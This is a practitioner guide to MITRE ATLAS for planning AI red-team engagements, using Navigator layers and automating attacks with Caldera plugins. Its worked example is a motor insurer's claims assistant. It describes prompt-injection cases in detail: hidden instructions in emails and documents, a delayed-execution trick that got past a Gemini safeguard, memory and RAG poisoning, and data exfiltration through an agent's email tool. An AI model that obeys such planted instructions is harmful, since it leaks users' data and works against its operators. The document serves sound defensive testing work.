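# Using MITRE ATLAS to plan AI red teaming, emulate attacks and label threat reports

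## What MITRE ATLAS is and how practitioners use it

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, an American organisation that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the catalogue and gives every entry a fixed code. Security teams use it to decide what to test, to script attacks that a machine can repeat, and to label what they find. The entries come from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security researchers, according to MITRE (2023).

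According to *MITRE ATLAS* by the training company CyberDefenders, ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors from industry and universities. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 13 case studies and 16 tactics, and 14 of the tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

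### What the catalogue contains

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured text file that software can read. The July 2026 release, *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, along with the case studies.

A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, and it forms one column of the matrix. The columns run from Reconnaissance, where the attacker gathers information, to Impact, where the attacker does the damage. All sixteen tactics except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have a counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers every level of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to control over the physical scene its sensors record. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to rehearse on. Attackers can do some of this preparation offline, where the defender has little chance to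 interfere.

Techniques are ways of achieving a tactic, and sub-techniques are narrower variants of them. A technique can appear under several tactics. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an attacker makes an AI agent use its tools, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

A mitigation is a countermeasure. MITRE links each one to particular techniques, usually with a sentence on how it helps, and lists the phases of a system's life in which it applies.

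Case studies describe one incident or demonstration as a sequence of techniques. AML.CS0004, for example, covers a fraud against a tax system that used face recognition to verify its users. MITRE divides it into eight steps, each with a technique code, a tactic and a pointer to the next step. The attackers bought identity data and face photographs on a black market, registered accounts, and acquired customised phones, a virtual-camera application and software that turns still photographs into video. They showed the video to the face recognition service, passed as their victims, and sent invoices to supposed clients. MITRE put the losses from an attack of this kind on a foreign tax authority at more than $77 million. Other case studies describe no crime. In AML.CS0000, which MITRE classes as an exercise, researchers at Palo Alto Networks evaded a malware detector modelled on their own company's.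 Anyone who reads the case studies as a record of criminal behaviour therefore has to check how MITRE classes each one.

Many entries also link to ATT&CK. Phishing (AML.T0052) links to ATT&CK's T1566, so a team that already tracks phishing can connect the two entries. Other matches are looser. Three separate ATLAS entries about searching technical publications link to the same ATT&CK technique, T1596, and many AI-specific techniques have no link.

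### One record, field by field

LLM Prompt Injection is the technique of making a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions by putting them into text that the model reads. Its record in the July 2026 file looks like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | Fixed code for reports and tools; "AML" is short for adversarial machine learning |
| Name | LLM Prompt Injection | Label for human readers |
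| Description | Malicious prompts cause a model to act in unintended ways, often by overriding its original instructions | Scope of the technique |
| References | None | Outside evidence |
| Created, modified | 25 October 2023; 27 May 2026 | Age of the entry and of its latest edit |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Kinds of system to which it applies |
| Maturity | Realized | Strength of the evidence for its use |
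| ATT&CK reference | None | Counterpart in the older catalogue |
| UUID, object type | A long machine-readable code; "technique" | Bookkeeping for software |

A technique's position in the matrix comes from a separate list of relationships at the end of the file, where MITRE assigns prompt injection (AML.T0051) to a single tactic, Execution. Yet the technique's description also presents it as a possible route of initial access, giving the attacker a foothold for further steps. A tester who works down the Initial Access column will find a related technique, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), but not prompt injection itself.

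Three more digits mark the sub-techniques. In Direct injection (AML.T0051.000), the attacker is a user of the model and types the instructions. In Indirect injection (AML.T0051.001), the instructions arrive through another channel, such as a web page or a database entry that the model retrieves. In Triggered injection (AML.T0051.002), a later user action or system event activates the instructions, and the target is usually an AI agent. The distinction matters for testing because a system that resists malicious instructions typed by a user may still follow them when they appear in a document it retrieves.

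### Maturity and platforms

MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025. Its release notes, *Updates* (2025), define maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The scale does not measure how much harm a technique does or how often it succeeds.

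A parent technique and its variants can have different grades. MITRE grades prompt injection as a whole and its Direct variant as Realized, but the Indirect and Triggered variants as only Demonstrated. Some grades don't seem to match the technique's description. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) has the lowest grade, Feasible, although its description cites several reported frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The grade may be out of date, since MITRE grades ordinary Phishing as Realized and so does not seem to reserve that grade for incidents in which the target was an AI system. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) present in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats. A planner who filters for Realized alone will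 miss deepfake phishing and indirect prompt injection.

The platform field has four values, whose meanings can be inferred from how the records use them. Enterprise covers attacks on the people and ordinary computer systems around an AI system, such as phishing, stolen passwords and reverse shells. Predictive AI refers to models that classify or score, such as malware detectors and face recognition. Generative AI refers to models that produce text or other content, and Agentic AI to systems in which a model can also call tools and take actions. A technique may have several values. Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) has all four, while AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which covers tampering with a tool so that it misleads or works against the agent using it, has only Agentic AI. A team testing a fraud classifier can therefore use the field to rule out much of the matrix before it starts.

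### Growth and release dates

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Ten months later, there were 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. Much of the new material concerns AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 of the new techniques and sub-techniques to a project by MITRE and sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks.

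The same project moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so any total needs a release date beside it. Published totals also differ in what they count. EC-Council, a certification body, lists 170 techniques and 57 case studies, and the technique count evidently includes sub-techniques. Its count of 35 mitigations suggests a release between late November 2025 and mid-July 2026, since MITRE added the two newest mitigations in the second half of July. For the July 2026 release, the version label, 2026.07, is safer to cite than the dates in the file, because the header gives 27 May as the last modification date while individual entries have dates as late as 31 July.

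### Three kinds of work, and two kinds of attack

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. MITRE made it a separate mitigation (AML.M0035) in July 2026 and recommends recurring exercises that cover the whole system: the model, its data and tools, the surrounding software, and the people who work with it. Red teamers may invent attacks that nobody has used, and they can change their approach when they encounter a defence.

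Adversary emulation is more constrained because the team repeats the documented behaviour of real attackers, step by step, to test a system and its defenders. Its value comes from fidelity and repetition, so it suits automation. Cunningham and Dotter, who call it threat emulation, describe initial scenarios of prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code lets the user choose the model, and MITRE plans to connect the code to Caldera, its automated emulation platform.

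Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that organisations gather and share so that defenders can act on it. Attack emulation and red teaming both draw on it. An analyst breaks an incident into techniques, an emulation team replays the sequence, and a red team uses it as a starting point for variations. ATLAS identifiers are supposed to let each group use the others' work without having to describe the techniques again.

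Much current threat intelligence about AI instead concerns attacks that people carry out with AI, where the target may be an ordinary server. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports on the AI company Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has also responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of their work. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these tools increase the speed and scale of attackers' techniques but don't change the techniques themselves. If so, the existing ATT&CK identifiers still fit most such intrusions.

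The scopes of ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap, however. ATLAS includes deepfake phishing, which targets people, and a technique in which malware relays its commands through a public AI assistant (AML.T0114), so an ATLAS identifier in a report does not prove that an AI system was the target. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

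### What practitioners expect from it

Some practitioners value ATLAS because it widens testing. Red teams tend to try the attacks their members already know. People who learned the trade on chatbots may spend weeks on jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety rules, and never ask who could alter the training data or the description of a tool. The matrix shows them those possibilities. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It recommends using ATLAS to support threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker could compromise a system. The report draws on the consultancy's own experience and gives no figures.

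Others think the main benefit is a common language for reports. CyberDefenders argues that before ATLAS, academic papers, vendors' blogs and conference talks each used their own words for the same attacks. Now a team that finds someone has copied its fraud model by querying it can report the attack under a technique's identifier, and another team can look up that technique and defend against it. On this view, ATLAS can be useful even if it never leads a tester to a new weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also wants its own taxonomy to be a common language. The latest draft, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a report in one vocabulary needs some translation into the other.

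A third group wants planning to start from the system under test. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, works from the four questions of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for the practice. The first question is "What are we working on?" Cheah considers ATLAS useful for the second, what can go wrong, but thinks a taxonomy is insufficient on its own. MITRE's advice on red teaming follows a similar order. A team should first document the system's uses, components and data flows, then agree the rules of the exercise and develop a threat model, and only then use ATLAS as a source of relevant adversary behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about which document planning should start from, and how much the matrix adds once a team has a good diagram of its system.

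People in these camps mean different things by "coverage". Suppose a company tests an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A tester types one malicious instruction into the chat window, the assistant refuses, and the tester marks AML.T0051 as tested. For someone who wants breadth, coverage has risen, because matrix coverage is the share of applicable techniques with at least one test. For someone who cares about reporting, coverage means the catalogue has a fitting identifier for whatever the team finds, and here AML.T0051.000 fits. A planner who began from the system would see a gap, since nobody has tried the path from an incoming email to the refund tool. In its *Blog Posts*, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has proposed another measure for ATT&CK, implementation coverage, which is the share of a technique's known implementations that the tests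 or detections address.

Matrix coverage also depends on how many techniques the catalogue lists. A team with tests for 50 of the 66 techniques listed in September 2025 could have reported 76 per cent coverage, if every technique applied to its system. Testing 50 techniques would cover about 50 per cent of the July 2026 matrix.

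## Planning a red-team engagement with ATLAS and Navigator layers

People who plan from ATLAS accept that new entries can lower their coverage figure, because each entry may describe an attack they had not thought of.

A team planning a test of an email assistant without a list of attack techniques would probably suggest prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of private data. They might not think of Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), where the attacker's text asks the model to wait for a later message or a keyword before it acts. Some assistants refuse to use sensitive tools while answering a message that contains untrusted text. In case study AML.CS0038, MITRE describes how the security blog Embrace the Red got round such a rule in Google's Gemini in February 2024 by planting instructions that took effect in the next turn of the conversation. Testers who don't know the technique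 may try a single message, see the defence hold and report a pass, without sending the second message needed to test for delayed execution.

A catalogue also helps a team justify what it leaves out. A brainstormed plan doesn't show which attacks the team failed to consider. With ATLAS, the team can go through every technique, mark it as in or out of scope, and record why. For example, it might exclude training data poisoning because the client trains no models. The client can correct that reason if it is wrong, and the team knows to revisit the exclusion if the client later starts to fine-tune a model.

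Both benefits depend on someone reading the entries rather than just ticking off their names. The Gemini case shows only how a list could help. Experiments would be needed to show whether teams that plan this way find more weaknesses.

### What a layer contains

A team can record its decisions in a Navigator layer. The Navigator is a web tool that draws the matrix and lets users colour, score and comment on each cell. MITRE designed it to do what people were already doing in spreadsheets, and users decide what the scores and colours mean. MITRE maintains a modified copy for ATLAS, called the ATLAS Navigator.

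The layer itself is a file in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read and write. It stores the team's additions, while the techniques themselves come from a separate data file. In version 4.4 of the layer format, which MITRE has published, these are the technique fields that matter most for planning:

| Field | Content | Use in a plan |
|---|---|---|
| techniqueID | The technique's identifier; the only compulsory field | Links the entry to a cell |
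| tactic | Short name of one tactic | Restricts the entry to one column |
| score | A number | Relevance, severity, priority or result |
| color | A fixed colour | Overrides the colour that the score would produce |
| comment | Free text | The test objective, or the reason for an exclusion |
| metadata | Pairs of names and values | Case study, tester, date, status |
| enabled | True or false | False greys the technique out |

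If the planner omits the tactic, the annotation appears in every column that contains the technique. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) would then be coloured in three columns, and a reader counting coloured cells would count one test three times.

The default colours can also mislead. They run from red at 0 to green at 100, which suits a layer that scores the strength of defences. On a priority scale from 0 to 9, every technique would appear red or nearly red, so the planner has to set a new range and usually new colours.

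The Navigator leaves a technique without a score uncoloured, but gives one with a score of zero a colour from the scale. Planners can use this to distinguish techniques nobody has examined from those somebody examined without finding anything. But the Navigator treats unscored techniques as zeros when the user sorts by score, and an optional setting makes it do the same when combining a technique's score with those of its sub-techniques.

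### Loading ATLAS and keeping the release fixed

The ATLAS Navigator is the simplest choice for a team that works only with ATLAS. Teams that already use the ordinary Navigator can load ATLAS into it from a file that MITRE publishes in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat data. The user opens a new tab, chooses "Create New Layer" and then "More Options", and enters the file's address.

The file must follow the structure that the threat-intelligence company dogesec describes in its guide to drawing ATLAS in the Navigator. A matrix object lists the tactics in the order their columns will appear. Each tactic has its ATLAS identifier and a short name, such as "reconnaissance". Each technique includes the short name of its tactic, which places it in a column, and has a field showing whether it is a sub-technique. Separate relationship objects link sub-techniques to their parents. If any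 of these is missing, according to dogesec, the Navigator may fail without an error message or draw a confusing matrix. A planner should therefore check a few known techniques before scoring anything. For instance, AML.T0093 should appear under both Initial Access and Persistence.

A saved layer of this kind stores the address of the data file, and the Navigator loads the file from that address when someone reopens the layer. If the address always leads to the newest release, the matrix under the team's scores can change mid-engagement. The team can avoid this by keeping a copy of one release at a fixed address, and can check for additions when it chooses to move to a new release. For example, a plan from early July 2026 would lack the three sub-techniques of AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which MITRE created on 31 July.

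Every layer must also name its domain, and version 4.4 of the format allows only ATT&CK's three (enterprise, mobile and industrial control systems). For anyone who writes layers with a script, it is safer to load ATLAS in Navigator, save an empty layer and have the script fill in the techniques than to guess what the header should contain.

### Combining scores from several layers

The Navigator can create a new layer from open layers. It assigns each open layer a letter, and the user types an expression that the tool calculates for each technique. With `a+b`, a technique scored 2 in one layer and 3 in the other gets 5. `(a+b)/2` gives the average, and `100-a` reverses a 0-to-100 scale. An expression can also be a test, such as `a>b`, which gives 1 where the first score is higher and 0 elsewhere. The user can join tests with "and", "or" and "not".

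A common use of Navigator layers is to find gaps in a company's defences. lopes.id's *Gap Analysis with MITRE Navigator* describes making one layer for the techniques a company can detect and another for those a particular attacker uses. If the attacker's layer is `a` and the detection layer is `b`, the expression `(a>0) and not (b>0)` marks the techniques that the attacker uses and the company would miss. Red teamers can replace the detection layer with a layer of their own tests. They should score every relevant technique in both layers, using zeros where necessary, so that the result does not depend on how the tool handles blanks.

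The Navigator can combine only layers of the same domain and version, and it allows at most ten open layers at a time. Larger calculations need a script, which is easy enough to write because the layers are plain JSON.

### Ready-made layers for case studies

MITRE also supplies layers for the ATLAS case studies. According to MITRE's *July 2022* (2022) release notes, each layer highlights the techniques in that case study's procedure, and a button on the case study's page opens or downloads the layer. A planner who finds a case study about a similar system can use its layer as a first draft of a test plan.

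A layer leaves out some of what the case study contains, however. The format has no field for the order of steps, so a theft that begins with a malicious email and ends with a stolen file appears as a set of coloured cells with no sequence. A technique that the attacker used twice still appears as one cell. Testers who want to repeat the attack have to go back to the procedure in the case study.

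Adding several of these layers together gives a count of how many case studies use each technique. This count is an unreliable measure of how common an attack is, because the case studies reflect what researchers choose to publish. A high count may only reflect the interests of a few prolific researchers. For example, Embrace the Red is the source of at least four case studies, on ChatGPT, Google Bard and Gemini, and all four rely on prompt injection.

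### Scoping a test of a claims assistant

Suppose a motor insurer runs an AI assistant for claims. Claimants and repair garages write to a shared inbox. The assistant reads each message and its attachments, then searches an index of policy documents and past claims for useful passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). It keeps notes about claimants and garages in a memory that persists across claims. It emails its replies without asking anyone, but a human claims handler approves every payment.

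The planner begins with a diagram of the system. MITRE recommends marking human decisions and trust boundaries on it. A trust boundary is where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. The inbox is an obvious one. The diagram also shows a less obvious one at the index the assistant searches. The insurer files incoming attachments there, so any member of the public can add material to it.

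#### Filtering by platform and maturity

The planner next removes techniques that do not fit. In the July 2026 release, 65 of the 101 techniques apply to Generative AI or Agentic AI. MITRE grades 25 of these as Realized, 35 as Demonstrated and 5 as Feasible. Dropping the Feasible ones leaves 60, a long list that two people could still read in a day.

Some techniques that the filters remove need a second look:

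- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) is only Feasible, but it covers false or malicious data in any source that an agent reads through a tool. If the assistant looks up repair prices in an outside database, the technique belongs in the plan.
- Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) has only the platform Predictive AI, although its description is about stolen logins to chat histories, agent control panels and customer support systems. The label looks like a mistake.
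- Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) has only the platform Enterprise, yet it includes web pages that carry prompt injections for an AI agent to read. The claims assistant does not browse the web, so the planner can leave this one out.

Closely related techniques can also have different maturity grades. MITRE grades Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) as Feasible and the sub-technique for discovering a system prompt (AML.T0069.002) as Demonstrated, though a tester would probably try both with the same messages.

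#### Scoring relevance from case studies

The planner now looks for attacks on similar systems. The closest is AML.CS0037, in which researchers at the security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one at McKinsey. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant. The researchers first looked for an inbox that an AI agent managed. They then used prompt injections to discover the agent's knowledge sources and tools, and wrote a prompt that made it collect private customer data and send it out with its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem and those prompts no longer work, but others may.

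Three more case studies cover parts of the claims assistant:

- In AML.CS0026, Zenity sent an email with false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's details before a transfer, the email made Copilot present the false ones with a trustworthy-looking reference.
- In AML.CS0024, researchers built a worm that spread between email assistants. The malicious message entered the index of past correspondence, and the assistant copied it into later replies along with private data.
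- In AML.CS0040, Embrace the Red hid instructions in a shared Google document. ChatGPT read them and saved false facts to its memory, where they remained in later conversations.

The planner can turn this into a first layer, `a`, for precedent. A technique gets 3 if researchers used it against an agent that handles customers' email on its own, 2 for an assistant that searches a user's email, 1 for any other AI assistant and 0 if there is no close case. A second layer, `b`, scores the consequences for this insurer from 1 (the attacker learns something useful) to 3 (many claimants' data or money is at risk). The expression `a*b` gives the priority:

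| Technique | Tactic | Precedent (`a`) | Consequence (`b`) | Priority (`a*b`) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access, Persistence | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AML.T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection | Execution | 3 | 2 | 6 |
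| AML.T0085.000 RAG Databases | Collection | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Persistence | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| AML.T0048.000 Financial Harm | Impact | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| AML.T0067.000 Citations | Defense Evasion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AML.T0064 Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AML.T0084.001 Tool Definitions | Discovery | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AML.T0080.000 Memory | Persistence | 1 | 3 | 3 |

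Memory poisoning ranks at the bottom, tied with two techniques that only gather information. That seems wrong, because a false note about a garage's bank account could affect every later claim that involves the garage. The low score comes mostly from the lack of a published attack on a system like this one. Averaging the two layers produces the same tie. The planner can find such cases with another expression, `(b>=3) and not (a>=2)`, which marks techniques with severe consequences and little precedent. Here it marks only memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000), and the planner moves it up by hand.

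MITRE recommends weighing likelihood against severity, and precedent is a weak substitute for likelihood. All four case studies are exercises by researchers, so the insurer can learn little from them about how often criminals will try such attacks. A score of 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3, but the scores are useful for deciding which tests to run first and for showing the client how the team decided.

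#### Exclusions and rules of engagement

The team needs to give a reason for each technique it will not test. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) does not apply, because the insurer rents its model and does no training. Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) is relevant, but a flood of requests could delay real claims, so the team leaves it for a test on a separate copy of the system. Another team covers phishing of the insurer's staff (AML.T0052) in its annual test. Disabled techniques all look the same on the matrix, so the planner needs to record the reason for each one in its comment field.

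The Navigator can also hide disabled techniques, which removes them from the picture but keeps them in the layer file. A client who receives only the picture can't see what the team left out. A team that chose ATLAS to justify its exclusions should leave the disabled techniques visible or send the file as well.

MITRE recommends that the rules of engagement cover the systems, accounts, data and techniques the team may use, along with test times, resource limits, evidence handling and stopping conditions. The team will probably have to revise the rules once it knows which techniques it wants to try. For the claims assistant, the rules might require invented claimants and a copy of the index, allow outgoing email only to addresses the team controls, and require the team to stop if a real person's data appears.

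#### From techniques to test objectives

"Test AML.T0070" is not yet an instruction that a tester can follow. Each technique needs an action and a result that counts as success:

| Technique | What the tester does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0086 | Emails the inbox from an unknown address and asks, in hidden text, for another claimant's file | A marker phrase from that file arrives in the tester's outside mailbox |
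| AML.T0070 | Attaches a false guide to repair costs to one claim, then opens an unrelated claim | The assistant uses the false figure in the unrelated claim |
| AML.T0067.000 | Sends an email that states an invented payment limit and asks the assistant to credit it to the policy | The reply gives the invented limit and cites the genuine policy document |
| AML.T0080.000 | Tells the assistant that a garage has changed its bank account, then opens a new claim a week later | The assistant gives the new account number in the later claim |

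The techniques at the bottom of the priority table may not need separate tests. Finding out which tools the assistant has is a natural first step in testing AML.T0086, and the tester can record it as part of that test.

MITRE also distinguishes measures of the AI's behaviour from measures of the effect on the wider system. For AML.T0086, the team could count the attempts in which the assistant addressed an email to the attacker, and separately count the files that left the company. If the mail server blocked every message, the assistant would have failed but the insurer would still have been protected. The team should repeat each attempt several times with different wording, because a language model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

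This excerpt from the priority layer contains a planned test, the technique that the planner moved up by hand, and an exclusion:

```json
"techniques": [
  {
    "techniqueID": "AML.T0086",
    "tactic": "exfiltration",
    "score": 9,
    "comment": "Can an outsider's email make the assistant send out another claimant's file?",
    "metadata": [
      { "name": "precedent", "value": "AML.CS0037" },
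      { "name": "status", "value": "planned" }
    ]
  },
  {
    "techniqueID": "AML.T0080.000",
    "tactic": "persistence",
    "score": 3,
    "color": "#7b3fb5",
    "comment": "Raised by hand: severe consequence, little precedent."
  },
  {
    "techniqueID": "AML.T0020",
    "enabled": false,
    "comment": "Excluded: the insurer trains no models."
  }
],
"gradient": {
  "colors": ["#ffffff", "#d7301f"],
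  "minValue": 0,
  "maxValue": 9
}
```

The scale runs from white to red, and the purple of AML.T0080.000 overrides the pale colour that a score of 3 would produce.

#### Recording the results

Results should go in a separate layer so that they do not overwrite the priorities. Each technique's score could be the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with zero meaning that every attempt failed and a blank meaning that the team never tried. Since the Navigator sometimes treats zero and blank scores alike, the metadata should also record whether the team tried the technique. The score does not show which versions of the attack the team tried, so the layer should link to the full test record.

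That record should include failed attacks as well as successful ones. MITRE also asks for how the defences behaved, any departures from the plan, and any gaps found in the threat model. Afterwards the team removes its test accounts, altered data and planted instructions. Cleanup matters more than usual for an assistant with a memory and a searchable index, because a forgotten test document could turn up in a real claim months later. MITRE suggests turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which the insurer can run again whenever the model, tools or prompts change.

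### Joining ATLAS and ATT&CK in one attack path

Real attackers would not confine themselves to the AI. Somebody who wants money from the insurer's customers might begin with ordinary phishing, use the assistant for one part of the job, and finish with ordinary fraud. Because ATLAS includes many of these ordinary steps, a team can write the whole path as one sequence:

| Step | Action | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
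|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker tricks an employee of a repair garage into giving away a password | AML.T0052 | T1566 |
| 2 | The attacker logs in to the garage's mailbox | AML.T0012 | T1078 |
| 3 | The attacker emails the insurer an invoice that contains hidden instructions | AML.T0093 | None |
| 4 | The assistant reads the invoice and follows the instructions | AML.T0051.001 | None |
| 5 | The assistant retrieves other claimants' files from the index | AML.T0085.000 | None |
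| 6 | The assistant emails the files to the attacker | AML.T0086 | None |
| 7 | The attacker poses as the insurer and asks the claimants for money | AML.T0073 | T1656 |

The insurer's security staff may already have alerts for the steps with ATT&CK identifiers, but they may well have none for steps 3 to 6. The table shows where existing defences could interrupt the attack and where the insurer depends on the assistant itself to stop it.

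The team has to check that each step supplies what the next one needs. In this path, steps 1 and 2 give the attacker an address that the insurer knows. If the assistant handles messages from approved garages less cautiously, a test that starts at step 3 from an unknown address could fail even though the complete path would work. To avoid having to break into a real garage, the team can ask the insurer to register a test garage, start from that mailbox, and record that it assumed steps 1 and 2 rather than testing them.

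The Navigator cannot show such a path in a single layer, because ATLAS and ATT&CK are different domains and no expression can combine them. You can keep one layer for each and put the same path name and step number in the metadata of both. A short script can then put the steps back in order.

Some ATLAS entries link to the same ATT&CK technique, so a planner should read the ATT&CK entry before copying its identifier into the path. For example, Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) both link to T1211, although stealing a password and switching off a security control need different alerts.

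## Automating attacks on AI systems with ATLAS plugins

Whenever the claims assistant changes, the insurer will want to rerun its tests, including those the assistant passed, because an update can weaken a defence that used to work. Repeating forty tests by hand could take days, so a busy team will probably repeat only a few.

The second argument that ATLAS widens testing is based on automation. Once a team has automated a technique, it can repeat the test after every change with little effort. In *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, Wilson (2025) applies this idea to one ATLAS mitigation, the guidelines developers use to keep a model's behaviour within bounds. Wilson argues that automated tests during development can show how well these guidelines work against prompt injection. Scanners such as Promptfoo already have ATLAS presets, but the goal of emulation is to run a whole attack, in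 which each step uses what earlier steps found.

However, repeating attacks doesn't cover techniques that nobody has scripted. The argument therefore depends on how many ATLAS techniques have working scripts, and for which kinds of system.

### How Caldera runs an operation

In Caldera, MITRE's open-source emulation platform, the tester controls the exercise from a server running on one computer. The tester installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine where the imagined attacker has a foothold. The agent contacts the server for instructions, runs them and sends back the results. By default it checks in about once a minute, and every two to eight seconds during an operation. These agents are ordinary programs, unrelated to the AI agents that ATLAS covers.

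Each attack step in Caldera is an ability. According to Caldera's *Learning the terminology*, an ability contains the commands to run, the operating systems they work on, any files they need and a reference to a parser, which is code that extracts useful details from the results. An ability also has a tactic and a technique identifier, so anyone reading the results can see which technique ran. For example, the sample ability in Caldera's *Basic Usage* scans for Wi-Fi networks and has the ATT&CK identifier T1016.

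An adversary profile is a list of abilities that represents one attacker. To start an operation, the tester chooses a profile, a group of agents and a planner, the module that decides what runs next. The default planner sends each agent one ability at a time, in the profile's order. The batch planner sends every ability that is ready, waits for the results, and then checks whether they have made more abilities possible.

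Caldera connects the steps with facts, which are named pieces of information such as a server's address. If one ability scans the network and finds a server, the parser saves the server's address as a fact, and Caldera inserts it into a gap in a later ability's command. If the scan finds three servers, Caldera prepares three versions of the command. If it finds none, the later ability doesn't run, because Caldera runs an ability only once it has every fact the ability requires. The tester can also supply facts at the start, for example to skip the scan and use an address the team already knows.

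Testers can also set some rules of engagement in the software. They can restrict an operation to one range of network addresses, or choose manual mode and approve each command. When the operation ends, cleanup commands undo its changes on the target computers, unless the testers have chosen to skip cleanup.

The server needs protection because it can send commands to every machine that runs an agent. MITRE recommends keeping it on a secure network and off the internet. In February 2025, the Caldera team told users to install a new version because of a security flaw.

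### Almanac, Arsenal and Counterfit

Caldera's own abilities come from ATT&CK. In 2023 MITRE released two plugins, Almanac and Arsenal, to bring in ATLAS.

According to MITRE's *Arsenal*, Almanac generates "adversary layers", which are sequences of operations based on ATLAS techniques. It seems to resemble Compass, a plugin listed in Caldera's *Plugin library* that produces layer files for the ATT&CK Navigator. The Arsenal plugin supplies the abilities needed to run a sequence of techniques.

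Microsoft and MITRE announced Arsenal in March 2023. They wanted security staff to be able to emulate attacks on machine-learning systems without a deep background in machine learning. They built it on Caldera because, according to Charles Clancy, a senior vice president at MITRE, other automated tools were better suited to research on specific weaknesses in a model than to the threats the model would face inside a company's network (MITRE, 2023). Arsenal's profiles therefore combine ordinary steps from Stockpile, Caldera's main collection of abilities, with AI-related steps that Arsenal adds.

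For attacks on the models themselves, Arsenal relies on Counterfit, a Microsoft tool that runs attacks from several libraries through one set of commands. The tester first defines a target, which is code that sends inputs to a model and returns its answers. Counterfit can then run any attack that suits the target's type of data. Microsoft's *Counterfit* lists 50 attacks for images, 19 for text and 13 for tables of data such as card transactions. Of the image attacks, 31 are simple edits such as blurring, rotating or adding an emoji.

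### From a network scan to an attack on a model

With Arsenal's "ML Model Evader" profile, an attacker tries to make a model misclassify images. The model runs on TorchServe, a program that makes models built with the PyTorch library available over a network. The attacker needs both of TorchServe's interfaces, the inference interface to send data and receive predictions, and the management interface to see which models the server hosts.

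MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* sets out the chain in seven steps:

| Step | What the ability does | What it provides |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for Counterfit and installs it if necessary | The attack library |
| 2 | Lists the machine's network addresses | The networks to search |
| 3 | Lists the ports on which the machine accepts connections | Services on the same machine |
| 4 | Finds other machines that are running and scans their ports | Possible model servers |
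| 5 | Looks for TorchServe's two interfaces | Their addresses and the models behind them |
| 6 | Matches each model to the address that accepts its inputs | A place to send images |
| 7 | Builds a Counterfit target for the model and attacks it | Images designed to mislead the model |

Steps 2 to 4 would look much the same in an attack on a payroll server. The attack becomes specific to AI at step 5, when Caldera starts collecting facts about models. Step 6 stores the address for predictions in a fact named `target.model_server.prediction_endpoint`, and step 7 passes that address to Counterfit. Nobody has to type it in, so the team can rerun the same profile after the company moves the model to another server.

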